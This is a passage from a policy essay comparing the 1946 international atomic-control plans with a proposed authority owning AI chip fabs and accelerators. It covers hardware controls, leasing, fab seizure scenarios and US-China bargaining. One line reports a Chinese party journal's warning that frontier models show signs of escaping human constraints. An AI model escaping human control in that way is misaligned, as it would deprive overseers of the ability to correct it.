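Nvidia has since moved away from its earlier opposition to tighter controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the mandatory location tool as part of that shift. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Scott's committee. Huang admitted to the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

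China has a different objection, which is that the controls could serve as back doors. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chinese government has an interest in promoting Huawei's chips, but its worry is reasonable, because a location check that American officials can read would tell them where China's computing power is, and an expiring licence would let them turn it off.

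### Fuel and chips compared

| | Denatured uranium | Accelerators with hardware controls |
|---|---|---|
| What the safeguard rests on | The chemical likeness of two isotopes | Secret keys, correct code and a casing that resists tampering |
| What it takes to undo it | A separation plant and one to three years, by the 1946 estimate | A skilled laboratory, for an unknown time |
| Whether one success carries over | No, every kilogram needs the same work | Often, to every chip of the same design |
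| Whether others would notice | Probably, unless the plant is secret | Not necessarily |

Uranium's isotopes are hard to separate because they are chemically alike, whereas controls on a chip depend on designers, who often make mistakes. Even so, separating the isotopes has become easier since 1946. Centrifuge plants are far smaller than Oak Ridge, and fuel at 4 per cent uranium-235 has already had about two-thirds of the separation work that weapon-grade uranium requires. The twelve scientists' warning about existing plants now applies to every country that enriches its own fuel.

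How long a chip's controls would last is hard to estimate. Game consoles are a rough guide, since their makers also sell hardware to people who may want to defeat its restrictions. The protections on Microsoft's Xbox One lasted about a decade. Researchers published a serious flaw in Nintendo's Switch about a year after its launch, and Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold because the faulty code was permanent. A government that wanted a large training cluster would have far more resources than the hobbyists and pirates these companies faced.

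The Switch also shows why the third comparison matters most. Someone who removes the denaturant from one tonne of fuel has to repeat the work for the next, whereas a flaw in a chip's code can be used to unlock every chip with the same code at almost no cost. FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to make an attacker work on each chip separately. If a technician needed a full day for each accelerator, 100 technicians would take 1,000 working days, or about four years, to convert 100,000 of them. By then many of the chips would be out of date, and somebody would probably have noticed the work.

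Leasing also limits the damage from a flaw in the chips' security design. If the authority changed the design every year and leases lasted four years, a flaw in one year's design would affect only about a quarter of the leased chips at steady production, and the authority could recall those first.

An outsider has some chance of seeing a country undo denaturing, because the country would have to stop a reactor, remove the fuel and run a separation plant, and the missing fuel would show up in the accounts. A compromised accelerator looks the same from outside as an intact one and might keep sending normal reports. A chip that stops reporting may have been tampered with, but it may also have just failed. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded roughly 200 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory. At that rate, about 8 per cent of the chips would have such a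 fault each year, though some could return to service. An authority with a million chips on lease might have to investigate tens of thousands of faults a year, and it would still need inspectors to check serial numbers against the chips in the racks.

Hardware controls are therefore weaker than denatured uranium, and perhaps closer to denatured plutonium, which was thought safe until someone showed it wasn't. They could still delay smugglers and companies, but the authority should not rely on them alone to hold back a major government.

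### Chips already in use

None of this helps with accelerators that people already own. In 1946 the American government held nearly all the world's separated bomb material and could have handed it over. The 20 million or so AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 belong to many companies in many countries, and the owners of some are unknown.

The installed stock of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimated its total computing power at a little over 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would add 23 million more, making the stock at least two and a half times as large in a year.

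If that growth continued under the authority, uncontrolled chips would soon be a small minority, but they would remain important for much longer if the authority limited production for safety. The table starts with 100 units of uncontrolled computing power, 60 of them made in the previous year, and assumes that all new chips have controls and all old ones stay in use.

| Production after controls begin | Uncontrolled share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
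|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Output stays at 60 units a year | 63% | 36% | 25% |
| Output falls to 6 units a year | 94% | 85% | 77% |

An authority that cut chip production by 90% would thus make its hardware controls almost irrelevant for years. It would have to inspect the old chips directly, no matter how well the controls on new chips worked.

Old chips eventually lose their importance. Leading chips are used to train frontier models for about four years, and their owners can use them to run models for longer than that. Google and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts, and Amazon over five. Chips become outdated sooner when new ones improve faster, so an authority that slowed the introduction of new manufacturing processes would also keep existing chips without controls useful for longer.

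The authority could add some controls to existing chips through software. Fleet Intelligence already works on chips in the field. Hendrycks and colleagues class a firmware upgrade for location checks as a tame technical problem, but an owner with something to hide would not install it. They class confirming that owners have scrapped obsolete chips as a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clear solution.

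Otherwise, the authority could offer to exchange old accelerators for new leased ones. Replacing all the computing power in use at the end of 2026 would take about twenty months of Nvidia's current output. Owners would have a reason to accept if the new chips used less electricity and came with technical support that the authority denied to the old ones, but the chips the authority most wanted would be the last to be handed over.

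### Renting computing time instead

Instead of leasing out accelerators, the authority could keep them in its own data centres and rent out time on them. Customers would send their work over the network, as cloud customers of Amazon and Microsoft do now. They could not tamper with the chips because they would have no physical access to them, and the authority could cut off a customer at once without relying on a control built into the hardware.

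Renting would also deal with a weakness of location checks, which show where a chip is but not who is using it. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check. The Commerce Department has issued rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. Chatham House recommends controlling cloud access to powerful systems as well as controlling chips. A lease could require the customer to identify its own users, but an authority that ran the data centre would have the records itself.

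The drawback is that the authority would have to run a huge amount of hardware, and customers would have to trust it with sensitive work. The accelerators Nvidia is making in 2026 alone will draw about 6 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. Companies would be putting their most valuable models on computers run by an organisation with staff from rival countries. Recent Nvidia accelerators can encrypt a customer's work so that the data-centre operator cannot read it. That would protect trade secrets, but the authority would then see only the size and length of a job, not what the customer was doing. Governments would be even less willing than companies to use these computers if the work was military or intelligence-related. A host government could also seize the data centre, though it could seize leased chips too.

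A mixed arrangement looks more practical. The authority could lease accelerators in small groups with limited links, for running models and for modest research, and keep the large clusters for frontier training in its own data centres. Under the 1946 plan, the authority would similarly have leased out fuel for research reactors but kept the plants that made plutonium. The leased chips would need only moderately good controls, because a customer would gain little by defeating them on a few hundred accelerators. The authority would still have to watch for customers who secretly pooled their allotments, and DeepSeek's experience with slower links suggests that customers would find pooling worth trying.

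## Where the plants would stand and what a seizure would gain

Any plant an international body owns stands on some country's territory, and that country can seize it. The 1946 planners accepted that the Authority could never defend its plants against the host countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* allows for a United Nations guard but expects it to be "little more than a token".

The charter would protect countries by spreading dangerous plants and stockpiles among them to keep a strategic balance. A government that seized the plants on its soil would know that others had similar ones on theirs. Each host could still choose the site within its borders. In 1946 Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, and other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

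The consultants also wanted a seizure to yield little at first. The Authority would design its plants to be as harmless as possible and keep stocks of bomb material small, denatured or too dilute for weapons. A seizure would be an unmistakable danger signal, and they thought whoever seized the plants would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

*The Baruch Plan* is less reassuring, because Baruch thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. His estimate was for a first bomb, while the consultants had estimated the time needed to build an arsenal. He added that presumably nobody would start a war with only one bomb.

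The plan's security rested on this interval, but strategic balance alone would not have kept countries level. Suppose every host needs *T* months to get a bomb from its plant, the seizer has saved *P* months through secret preparation, and the others take *R* months to react. The seizer's lead is then

(*R* + *T*) − (*T* − *P*) = *R* + *P*

If *T* is 12, *P* is 6 and *R* is 2, the seizer has a bomb after 6 months and the others after 14. Making the plants harder to convert would delay both equally, so the lead would still be eight months. It would help only by giving other countries more time to force the seizer to back down, and only if one of them was willing to. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran chose a similar interval, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb.

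### Where leading-edge fabs are

Chipmaking in 2026 is about as unbalanced as bomb-making was in 1946. TSMC makes nearly all its 3 nm and 2 nm wafers in Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung, along about 250 kilometres of Taiwan's west coast, which faces China. It also does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. Samsung's most advanced fabs are mainly in South Korea and Intel's in the United States.

TSMC is building abroad, but much more slowly than at home.

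| TSMC plant | Most advanced process | Announced | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, new fab | 3 nm | October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | May 2020 | End of 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | December 2022 | Second half of 2027 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 12 nm | November 2021 | End of 2024 |
| Dresden, Germany | 12 nm | August 2023 | End of 2027 |

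TSMC expects to finish a 3 nm fab in Taiwan in under two years, compared with nearly five in Arizona. This comparison uses the Tainan date from Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) and the date for the second Arizona fab from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC began work on the fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 and has not given a production date for it. The third Arizona fab is due to receive its machines in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

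TSMC's spending in Arizona gives a rough idea of what it would cost to spread fabs around the world. In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for at least four more plants and some packaging facilities there, or at most about $25 billion per plant (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). The first Kumamoto fab cost about $8.6 billion and the Dresden fab will cost about €10 billion, but neither can make leading AI processors.

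If late-2026 targets are met, TSMC will be able to process about 280,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 2 nm. Reducing Taiwan's share to a fifth without changing the total would require capacity for 224,000 wafers a month elsewhere, or about eleven fabs that each process 20,000 a month. At $25 billion per fab, they would cost about $280 billion, slightly more than the $265 billion TSMC has pledged for Arizona.

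Spreading only AI chip production would cost much less. Making Nvidia's 2026 accelerators takes between 23,000 and 77,000 wafers a month, depending on yields and on how many supporting chips one counts. Four fabs in four different countries, each processing 20,000 wafers a month, could supply them all for about $100 billion.

Taiwan would have reason to object. Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because it gives other countries a motive to defend the island. The government also requires TSMC to keep its newest process at home. Moving production abroad would make other countries less vulnerable to a seizure of Taiwan's fabs, but it might make Taiwan less safe.

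### What a seized fab would need

A government that seized an enrichment plant in 1946 would have needed uranium, electricity and people who could run it. A fab needs a steady supply of goods and services from several countries. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, lists Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States among the main countries in the supply chain.

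Keeping the machines running would probably be the first serious problem. EUV machines need frequent maintenance and replacement parts from ASML, and other essential equipment comes from American and Japanese makers whose engineers also work inside the fab. Governments might also restrict lenses and mirrors, photomasks, specialty gases and minerals such as gallium, according to Deloitte. The seizer could use the photomasks already in the building to copy Nvidia's current processors without Nvidia's help, but it would need new masks for a new design.

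A fab can't simply switch to local chemicals. In 2019 a faulty batch of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, ruined so many wafers at one TSMC fab that the company lost about $550 million in sales that quarter. Advanced photoresist comes mostly from Japan and deteriorates in storage. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

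ASML might also shut down seized machines remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company could do this to its EUV machines in Taiwan and had told the Dutch government so. ASML declined to comment, and nobody has said publicly how the shutdown works. If it relies on an outside signal, a prepared host could cut the connection first. A machine that stopped unless ASML regularly renewed its permission would be harder to keep running, but a fault, or the theft of ASML's keys, could then halt chip production worldwide.

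Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that, as he understands it, the United States would destroy TSMC's plants with missiles if it lost Taiwan. This is not an announced policy. In 2023, when an American congressman raised the idea of blowing up the plants, Taiwan's defence minister replied that his forces would not tolerate it.

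### A year after a seizure

Suppose a government seizes a fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month and uses them all for AI processors. Each wafer supplies about 21 two-die accelerators, on the earlier assumptions about yield and packaging. Nvidia's average accelerator in 2026 has the computing power of about 3.9 H100s.

A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so the seizer also captures some 60,000 part-finished wafers and can complete some of them immediately. The accelerators follow about four months later, if Epoch AI's estimate of 16 weeks between making the processor and shipping the finished unit still applies. If output falls by a fraction *f* each month as parts and chemicals run out, the number of wafers finished in *n* months is

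20,000 × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*) / *f*

Only wafers finished in the first eight months become accelerators within a year.

| Monthly fall in output | Accelerators after 6 months | Accelerators after 12 months | H100-equivalents after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840,000 | 3.4 million | 13 million |
| 10% | 800,000 | 2.4 million | 9.3 million |
| 25% | 730,000 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 50% | 630,000 | 840,000 | 3.3 million |

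The rate of decline is a guess, and output might fall by more than 25 per cent a month without ASML's engineers. If ASML shut down the EUV machines on the first day, the seizer could still finish the wafers that had already passed their last EUV step. If those were a third of the part-finished wafers, they would yield about 420,000 accelerators. The 1946 planners could keep stocks of bomb material small, but a working fab always holds about three months' production.

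These figures hold only if the seizer has packaging and memory. At eight stacks per accelerator, 1.5 million accelerators would need about 12 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, nearly as many as China had stockpiled by the end of 2024. A seizer without such a stockpile might finish almost no accelerators. Stockpiling memory, photoresist and spare parts would be the modern equivalent of Baruch's "secret preparation", and the authority could watch for it. The need for supporting chips would reduce the total further. With SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of wafers per accelerator, every figure in the table falls by more than two-thirds.

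How much this matters depends on how many chips the country already has. The world's installed stock at the end of 2026 is roughly 38 million H100-equivalents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If that share has held, the United States would have about 28 million. Romeo Dean, Larsen's colleague, says in the Reserve podcast that the United States has five or six times as much AI computing power as China, so China would have about 5 million.

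If output fell by 25 per cent a month, a year's production from the seized fab would increase the American stock of computing power by about a fifth but would more than double China's. A host with 2 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents, would have more than eight times as much by the end of the year. A small neutral country would therefore gain the most, proportionally, from seizing a fab, even though it might look like the safest place for one.

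The installed stock of chips is still the greater danger to the agreement as a whole. Its owners can use it on the day the agreement collapses, while a seized fab would supply no new accelerators for about four months. A seizure would matter more if the authority had stopped the stock from growing, because the country that seized the fab would then be the only one adding chips.

Spreading fabs across countries therefore cannot provide the year of warning that the 1946 planners counted on. A strategic balance for AI would have to include the data centres.

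### Plan A and data centres as hostages

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes a balance of this kind. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip companies keep their plants. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that the plants would sell only to licensed customers and admit auditors from both countries. The project estimates the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

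The plan's most unusual feature is "mutually assured compute destruction", which the planners added after playing war games. Larsen says that in these games the agreement kept breaking down after a few years, by which time there were far more chips to race with. He guesses that ten times as much computing power would make an AI-driven burst of AI progress about five times as fast. For *k* times as much, the speed-up would be

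5^(log₁₀ *k*) ≈ *k*^0.7

A hundredfold increase would therefore compress 250 days of progress into ten.

To prevent this, each power would put its new data centres where the other could seize them. The scenario places American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side would try to seize the other's chips, but the owners' staff would destroy them first, perhaps with acid or small explosives. Each country could keep chips made before the agreement at home, so both would return to roughly their old positions.

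Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the planners, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the data centres should be abroad. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia, he explains, a world war could follow. Under the plan, each power's chips would also carry expiring licences, which its rival would renew. Larsen doesn't want to rely on the licences, because somebody might hack them.

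Under the 1946 proposal, the Authority would have given each major power plants it could seize if another power seized plants first. Plan A instead puts each power's property within its rival's reach. Using data centres rather than fabs makes sense because existing chips are the more immediate danger. Destroying fabs would leave those chips running and would also cut off the supply of new phones and computers.

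It is less clear whether either government would carry out the threat. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, pointed out that a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and might prefer to let a violation pass. Kokotajlo wants that loss to be large, so that nobody uses the threat in a trade dispute. He concedes that if a rival's project seemed probably safe but possibly disastrous, other countries might back down.

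The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also start the destruction because its rival would lose more. One of the planners replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it does not address the essay's point that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without agreed rules for settling disputes.

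Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that valuable and deliberately vulnerable sites invite sabotage, pre-emptive seizure or hasty destruction after a false alarm. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. Kokotajlo expects some countries to volunteer because hosting would give them influence, including the power to destroy the data centres. A superpower might find it hard to accept that a host could do this.

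A chip authority could avoid part of the problem by using a narrower trigger, the seizure of a fab or data centre. A seizure is visible, as the 1946 planners stressed, and nobody has to judge an AI model to recognise it. If members agreed that a seizure would automatically end deliveries and servicing for the country responsible, they could respond without destroying anything.

### Whether spreading plants spreads the danger

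Spreading the Authority's plants among countries for strategic balance would have brought many of those countries closer to a bomb. Baruch thought that a country starting from scratch might need several years to build one, but that a country hosting a plant might need only 12 months after seizing it. The 1946 planners could accept this because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway.

The same objection applies to fabs, most strongly in China. Dean guesses that if China could buy EUV machines, it would take about a year to learn to use them at 3 nm and three or four years to match Western production. Even one machine might help its engineers build their own. An authority that put a leading-edge fab in China for the sake of balance would give China the machines and training that export controls now deny it. The objection is weaker for the United States and South Korea, where Intel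 and Samsung already have comparable processes.

The authority could reduce the problem by dividing the stages of production among countries, as in the Urenco version of a joint fab, instead of building a complete set of plants in each. Processors might come from two or three countries, memory from others, and packaging from a country that made neither. Anyone who seized one plant would lack the rest of the chain. This would also spread less knowledge than the 1946 plan, which depended on different countries having similar plants.

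The drawback is that more governments could stop production, as China did to Nexperia's customers through a single packaging plant. Two sites for each stage, in countries unlikely to act together, would reduce that risk, but they would cost more and spread some knowledge more widely.

A division by stages also gives China little security if it gets none of the sensitive plants. The authority could compensate by delivering accelerators early and letting China hold a reserve, but every chip in that reserve would add to the stock China could use immediately if the agreement failed.

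## Whether rival powers would agree, above all the one that is behind

China could never be certain of supply from plants in other countries, so its leaders would need a strong reason to join a chip authority. Soviet leaders faced a similar choice in 1946, and their diplomats and scientists objected to international ownership itself, as well as to the American schedule and the loss of the veto.

### Why the Soviet Union rejected ownership

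Gromyko gave the main public explanation to the Security Council on 5 March 1947. He argued that a body with the right to own atomic plants and license related work could interfere in a country's economy almost without limit. He expected its majority to make one-sided decisions and said the Soviet people could not count on that majority's goodwill. His government would therefore not let such a body decide the fate of its economy.

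The American plan gave him some grounds for this. If the Soviet Union had wanted more atomic power than the strategic balance allowed, it would have had to ask permission from a body in which its opponents held most of the votes.

The Soviet Union said it would accept inspection of atomic plants but not international ownership. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records Gromyko's charge that June that Baruch's plan would create "a sort of international trust for the production of atomic energy", which American monopolies would run as they saw fit. In the same speech he accepted that inspection of atomic plants could supplement a ban on the bomb. A Soviet proposal of June 1947 had already offered regular inspection of plants that would stay in national hands, with special investigations if inspectors suspected a violation.

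The physicist Skobeltsyn had argued against international ownership privately in his letter of 12 October 1946 to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project. Under the American plan, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to stop its independent work and hand it to an international body, which would then help the country build plants it would not fully own. He thought the Soviet Union should refuse such help and do the work itself. His letter is better evidence than Gromyko's speeches because he was not trying to persuade the public.

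The cables between Stalin and Molotov that autumn reveal less about ownership because they mostly concern the wording of resolutions on a ban, arms cuts and inspection. In work published by the Wilson Center, Holloway argues that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly while his own bomb programme went ahead. On this reading, it made sense for Stalin to criticise Baruch's plan and offer a coherent alternative, whether or not an agreement was possible.

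If Holloway is right, Gromyko's economic objections were partly a cover for the bomb programme. But they were probably sincere as well, since Soviet officials raised the same objection when bombs were not at issue. In July 1947 Molotov walked out of talks on American aid for rebuilding Europe, complaining of interference in national economies.

### The follower's dilemma

A country that is behind usually gives up more than the leader by joining an international owner, even if both accept the same duties. Its engineers stop learning while the leader's engineers keep what they have learned, so the gap between them stays open. While the agreement lasts, the follower depends on a body in which its rival may have more votes. If the agreement fails, the follower has to restart its own programme after years of neglect.

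Suppose the follower must close its own plants to join. It can expect more chips inside the authority than outside only if

*q* × *s* × *W* > *a*

where *W* is the authority's yearly output, *s* is the share it promises the follower, *q* is the chance that it delivers, and *a* is what the follower could make alone.

Nvidia and Huawei together will make the equivalent of about 24 million H100s in 2026, including 880,000 from Huawei. If an authority made the same amount and promised China a fifth, or 4.8 million, China could expect to get more than Huawei makes as long as the chance of delivery was above 18 per cent. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year by 2030. If the authority had held output at the 2026 level, China would then need at least half of it to match what it could make alone, even if delivery were certain. An authority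 that capped production for safety would therefore have to offer China a larger share every year.

Chinese leaders would probably also demand a much higher chance of delivery than 18 per cent, because they would care less about the average outcome than about the risk of ending up with no deliveries and no plants.

China was once behind in nuclear weapons too. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb, but in 1959 it refused to deliver one, and in 1960 it withdrew its experts. China named its own bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. In 1963 it denounced the treaty banning most nuclear tests as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It did not join the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1984 or the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

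The Soviet Union followed a similar course. It was sceptical of Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an atomic agency, but joined the negotiations because it saw a chance to gain political influence and scientific contacts. By the time the agency opened in 1957, the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb, and the agency had no power to take over its plants. Both countries joined international bodies once they had much less to lose by doing so. Waiting that long would not work for a chip authority, because by then chip production might no longer be concentrated enough to take over.

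Several things might persuade a follower to join earlier. The simplest to offer is an assured supply of chips, but Iran's experience with Eurodif shows that such a promise may be worth little after relations break down. A share of the technology would let the follower restart production alone, so the leader would hesitate to grant it. Plants on the follower's soil would give it something to seize if deliveries stopped, though a seized fab would soon need foreign parts.

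Fear of the technology could also persuade the country that is behind to agree, but only if it fears the technology in anyone's hands, including its own. A government that fears only its rival's lead has a reason to race. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, fear of nuclear war helped bring about a hotline between Washington and Moscow and the test ban that China denounced, but neither agreement required the two powers to give up any weapons or plants.

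### What China wants in 2026

China is turning down some of the foreign chips it could buy. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips that American licences allow, because China was building its own industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This suggests that access to chips alone would not be enough to win China's agreement. China might still accept a better offer, since the H200 is an older chip with a 25 per cent tariff, and Washington could stop the sales at any time.

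Beijing also defends self-sufficiency as a principle. In October, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that every country had a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). He was speaking mainly about poorer countries, but if the principle were applied to chips, it would be hard to reconcile with an authority that owned every advanced fab.

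Export controls have strengthened this view. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, accused "certain countries" of cutting up the AI supply chain with repeated unilateral controls and of bypassing the United Nations to form small clubs. It appeared on 16 November 2026, the day the US Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Beijing would see a chip authority founded by the United States and its allies as another such club.

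China's proposals give international bodies a much more modest role. President Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. It has 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify its founding agreement, as Xinhua reported in November. The foreign ministry says the organization will focus on practical cooperation and building AI capabilities in developing countries. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, prefers to address larger questions of governance through the UN, according to China Daily (2026). China's one vote among many would count for more at the UN than in a body that gave votes to the biggest buyers of chips.

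Chinese officials have also become more open about the dangers of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements, including a call for the international community to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". The *Qiushi* essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion" and perhaps threaten human survival.

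That kind of fear could eventually make a follower accept limits on itself, but there is little sign of it in Chinese policy so far. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs (2026) points out that the essay does not call for slowing down and may represent only the journal's view. Chinese AI companies are openly working towards systems that improve themselves. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The essay recommends a gradual, flexible system of cooperation, which is far less than handing over chip plants.

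### How China differs from the Soviet Union

China is much more closely tied to its rival's economy than the Soviet Union was. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little once wartime aid ended, but China and the United States still trade on a huge scale, and their governments have proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. Bessent says Washington wants to "de-risk" without separating the two economies. Trade gives both sides more to offer in a bargain and more ways to punish each other if the bargain fails. Truman and Stalin also met only once, at Potsdam in 1945, whereas Trump and Xi were due to hold the last of four planned meetings in mid-December 2026.

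Foreigners also know far more about China's chip industry, from its products and from satellite images, than the Americans knew about the Soviet atomic programme, so inspectors in Chinese fabs would reveal fewer new military targets than a search for Soviet uranium mines would have. But they might expose smuggled chips and Western equipment that suppliers were not supposed to sell, and the secret lithography project would be even harder to open to inspectors. Inspecting data centres would be more like the Soviet case, because some of them probably do military work.

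The greatest difference is in materials. In 1946 the Soviet Union was still searching for uranium, while China now dominates the supply of gallium and refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many kinds of precision equipment. China used this position in October 2025 to announce export controls on rare earths that covered some uses in advanced chipmaking, then suspended them after a deal with Trump. China and the United States reached no new agreement on rare earths in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

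China could respond to a halt in chip deliveries by stopping its own deliveries of materials. This would make a chip authority's promises to China more credible than the proposed atomic authority's promises to Moscow were in 1946. The advantage is temporary, though, because some other countries are already building refineries.

### Why the countries with the plants might refuse

While it was ahead, the United States would have to let an international body help its main rival. In the example above, China's share of new computing power would rise from about 4 per cent to 20 per cent. Bessent called American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington would also lose much of its power to tighten or loosen restrictions on chip sales during trade talks. If the agreement were a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would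 have to approve it.

President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). Later that week, during Xi's state visit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they would agree on "joint guardrails". Bessent reported only one concrete point, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions.

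Trump's position has softened towards talks, but not towards shared ownership. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after Shenzhen. Even the talks may not last. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of American president, mainly because generalist diplomats ran it without support from technical institutions.

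The other governments would have their own reasons to refuse. Taiwan would share control of its most important industry with a government that claims the island. The Netherlands has unusual influence in Washington and Beijing for a small country because it has a say over where ASML's machines go, and it would lose that say. Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, and its memory companies have large plants in China that Beijing could disrupt if Seoul joined an authority China opposed.

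These governments might still see some advantage in an authority, because they have to adapt to American decisions now. Chatham House argues that Washington's changing rules have left the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan with confidence, and that American allies should be careful about relying on AI systems controlled by others. These governments might prefer voting in an authority to learning of new rules from Washington. But they can also protect themselves by keeping control of their own chip industries.

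At the United Nations in September, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop an open-source frontier model, so that none would become a vassal of the great powers (Jeong (2026), in iNews24). His plan does not cover fabs, and France has no leading-edge fab to contribute.

AI companies have not asked for international ownership either. Several American industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown in September. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of the model-sharing company Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). A slowdown might require a limit on chips, but a company can support a slowdown without agreeing to put TSMC under an international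 body.

These calls could even make an agreement harder if Beijing saw them as an attempt to protect those in the lead. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. Beijing could easily revive Gromyko's complaint about an American trust if the leading companies helped write the rules.

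### What each side would have to give up first

A workable package would have to give China something before it lost the ability to make chips on its own, and give the United States some assurance before China received many more chips. The table lists four possibilities.

| Package | What China would gain | What China would give up first | What the United States and its partners would give up first |
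|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for inspection | A fixed share of leading accelerators, while keeping its own plants | Secrecy about output at its advanced chip and memory plants | Export limits on that share |
| Chips for materials | The same share, with a way to retaliate if deliveries stop | Freedom to restrict gallium and rare earths | Export limits on that share |
| Matched limits on output | A slower American build-up | Its plans for much larger chip production | Much of the planned growth in AI chip output |
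| Joint ownership of all advanced fabs | Votes, and a leading-edge plant on its soil | Its advanced fabs and independent lithography work | Their own fabs, and the ban on sending EUV machines to China |

Joint ownership of all advanced fabs is closest to the 1946 plan and the least likely to succeed. China would have to abandon its independent route before knowing whether the authority would treat it fairly. The United States and its partners would have to send China the machines they most want to keep from it. If the agreement failed, China would keep what its engineers had learned.

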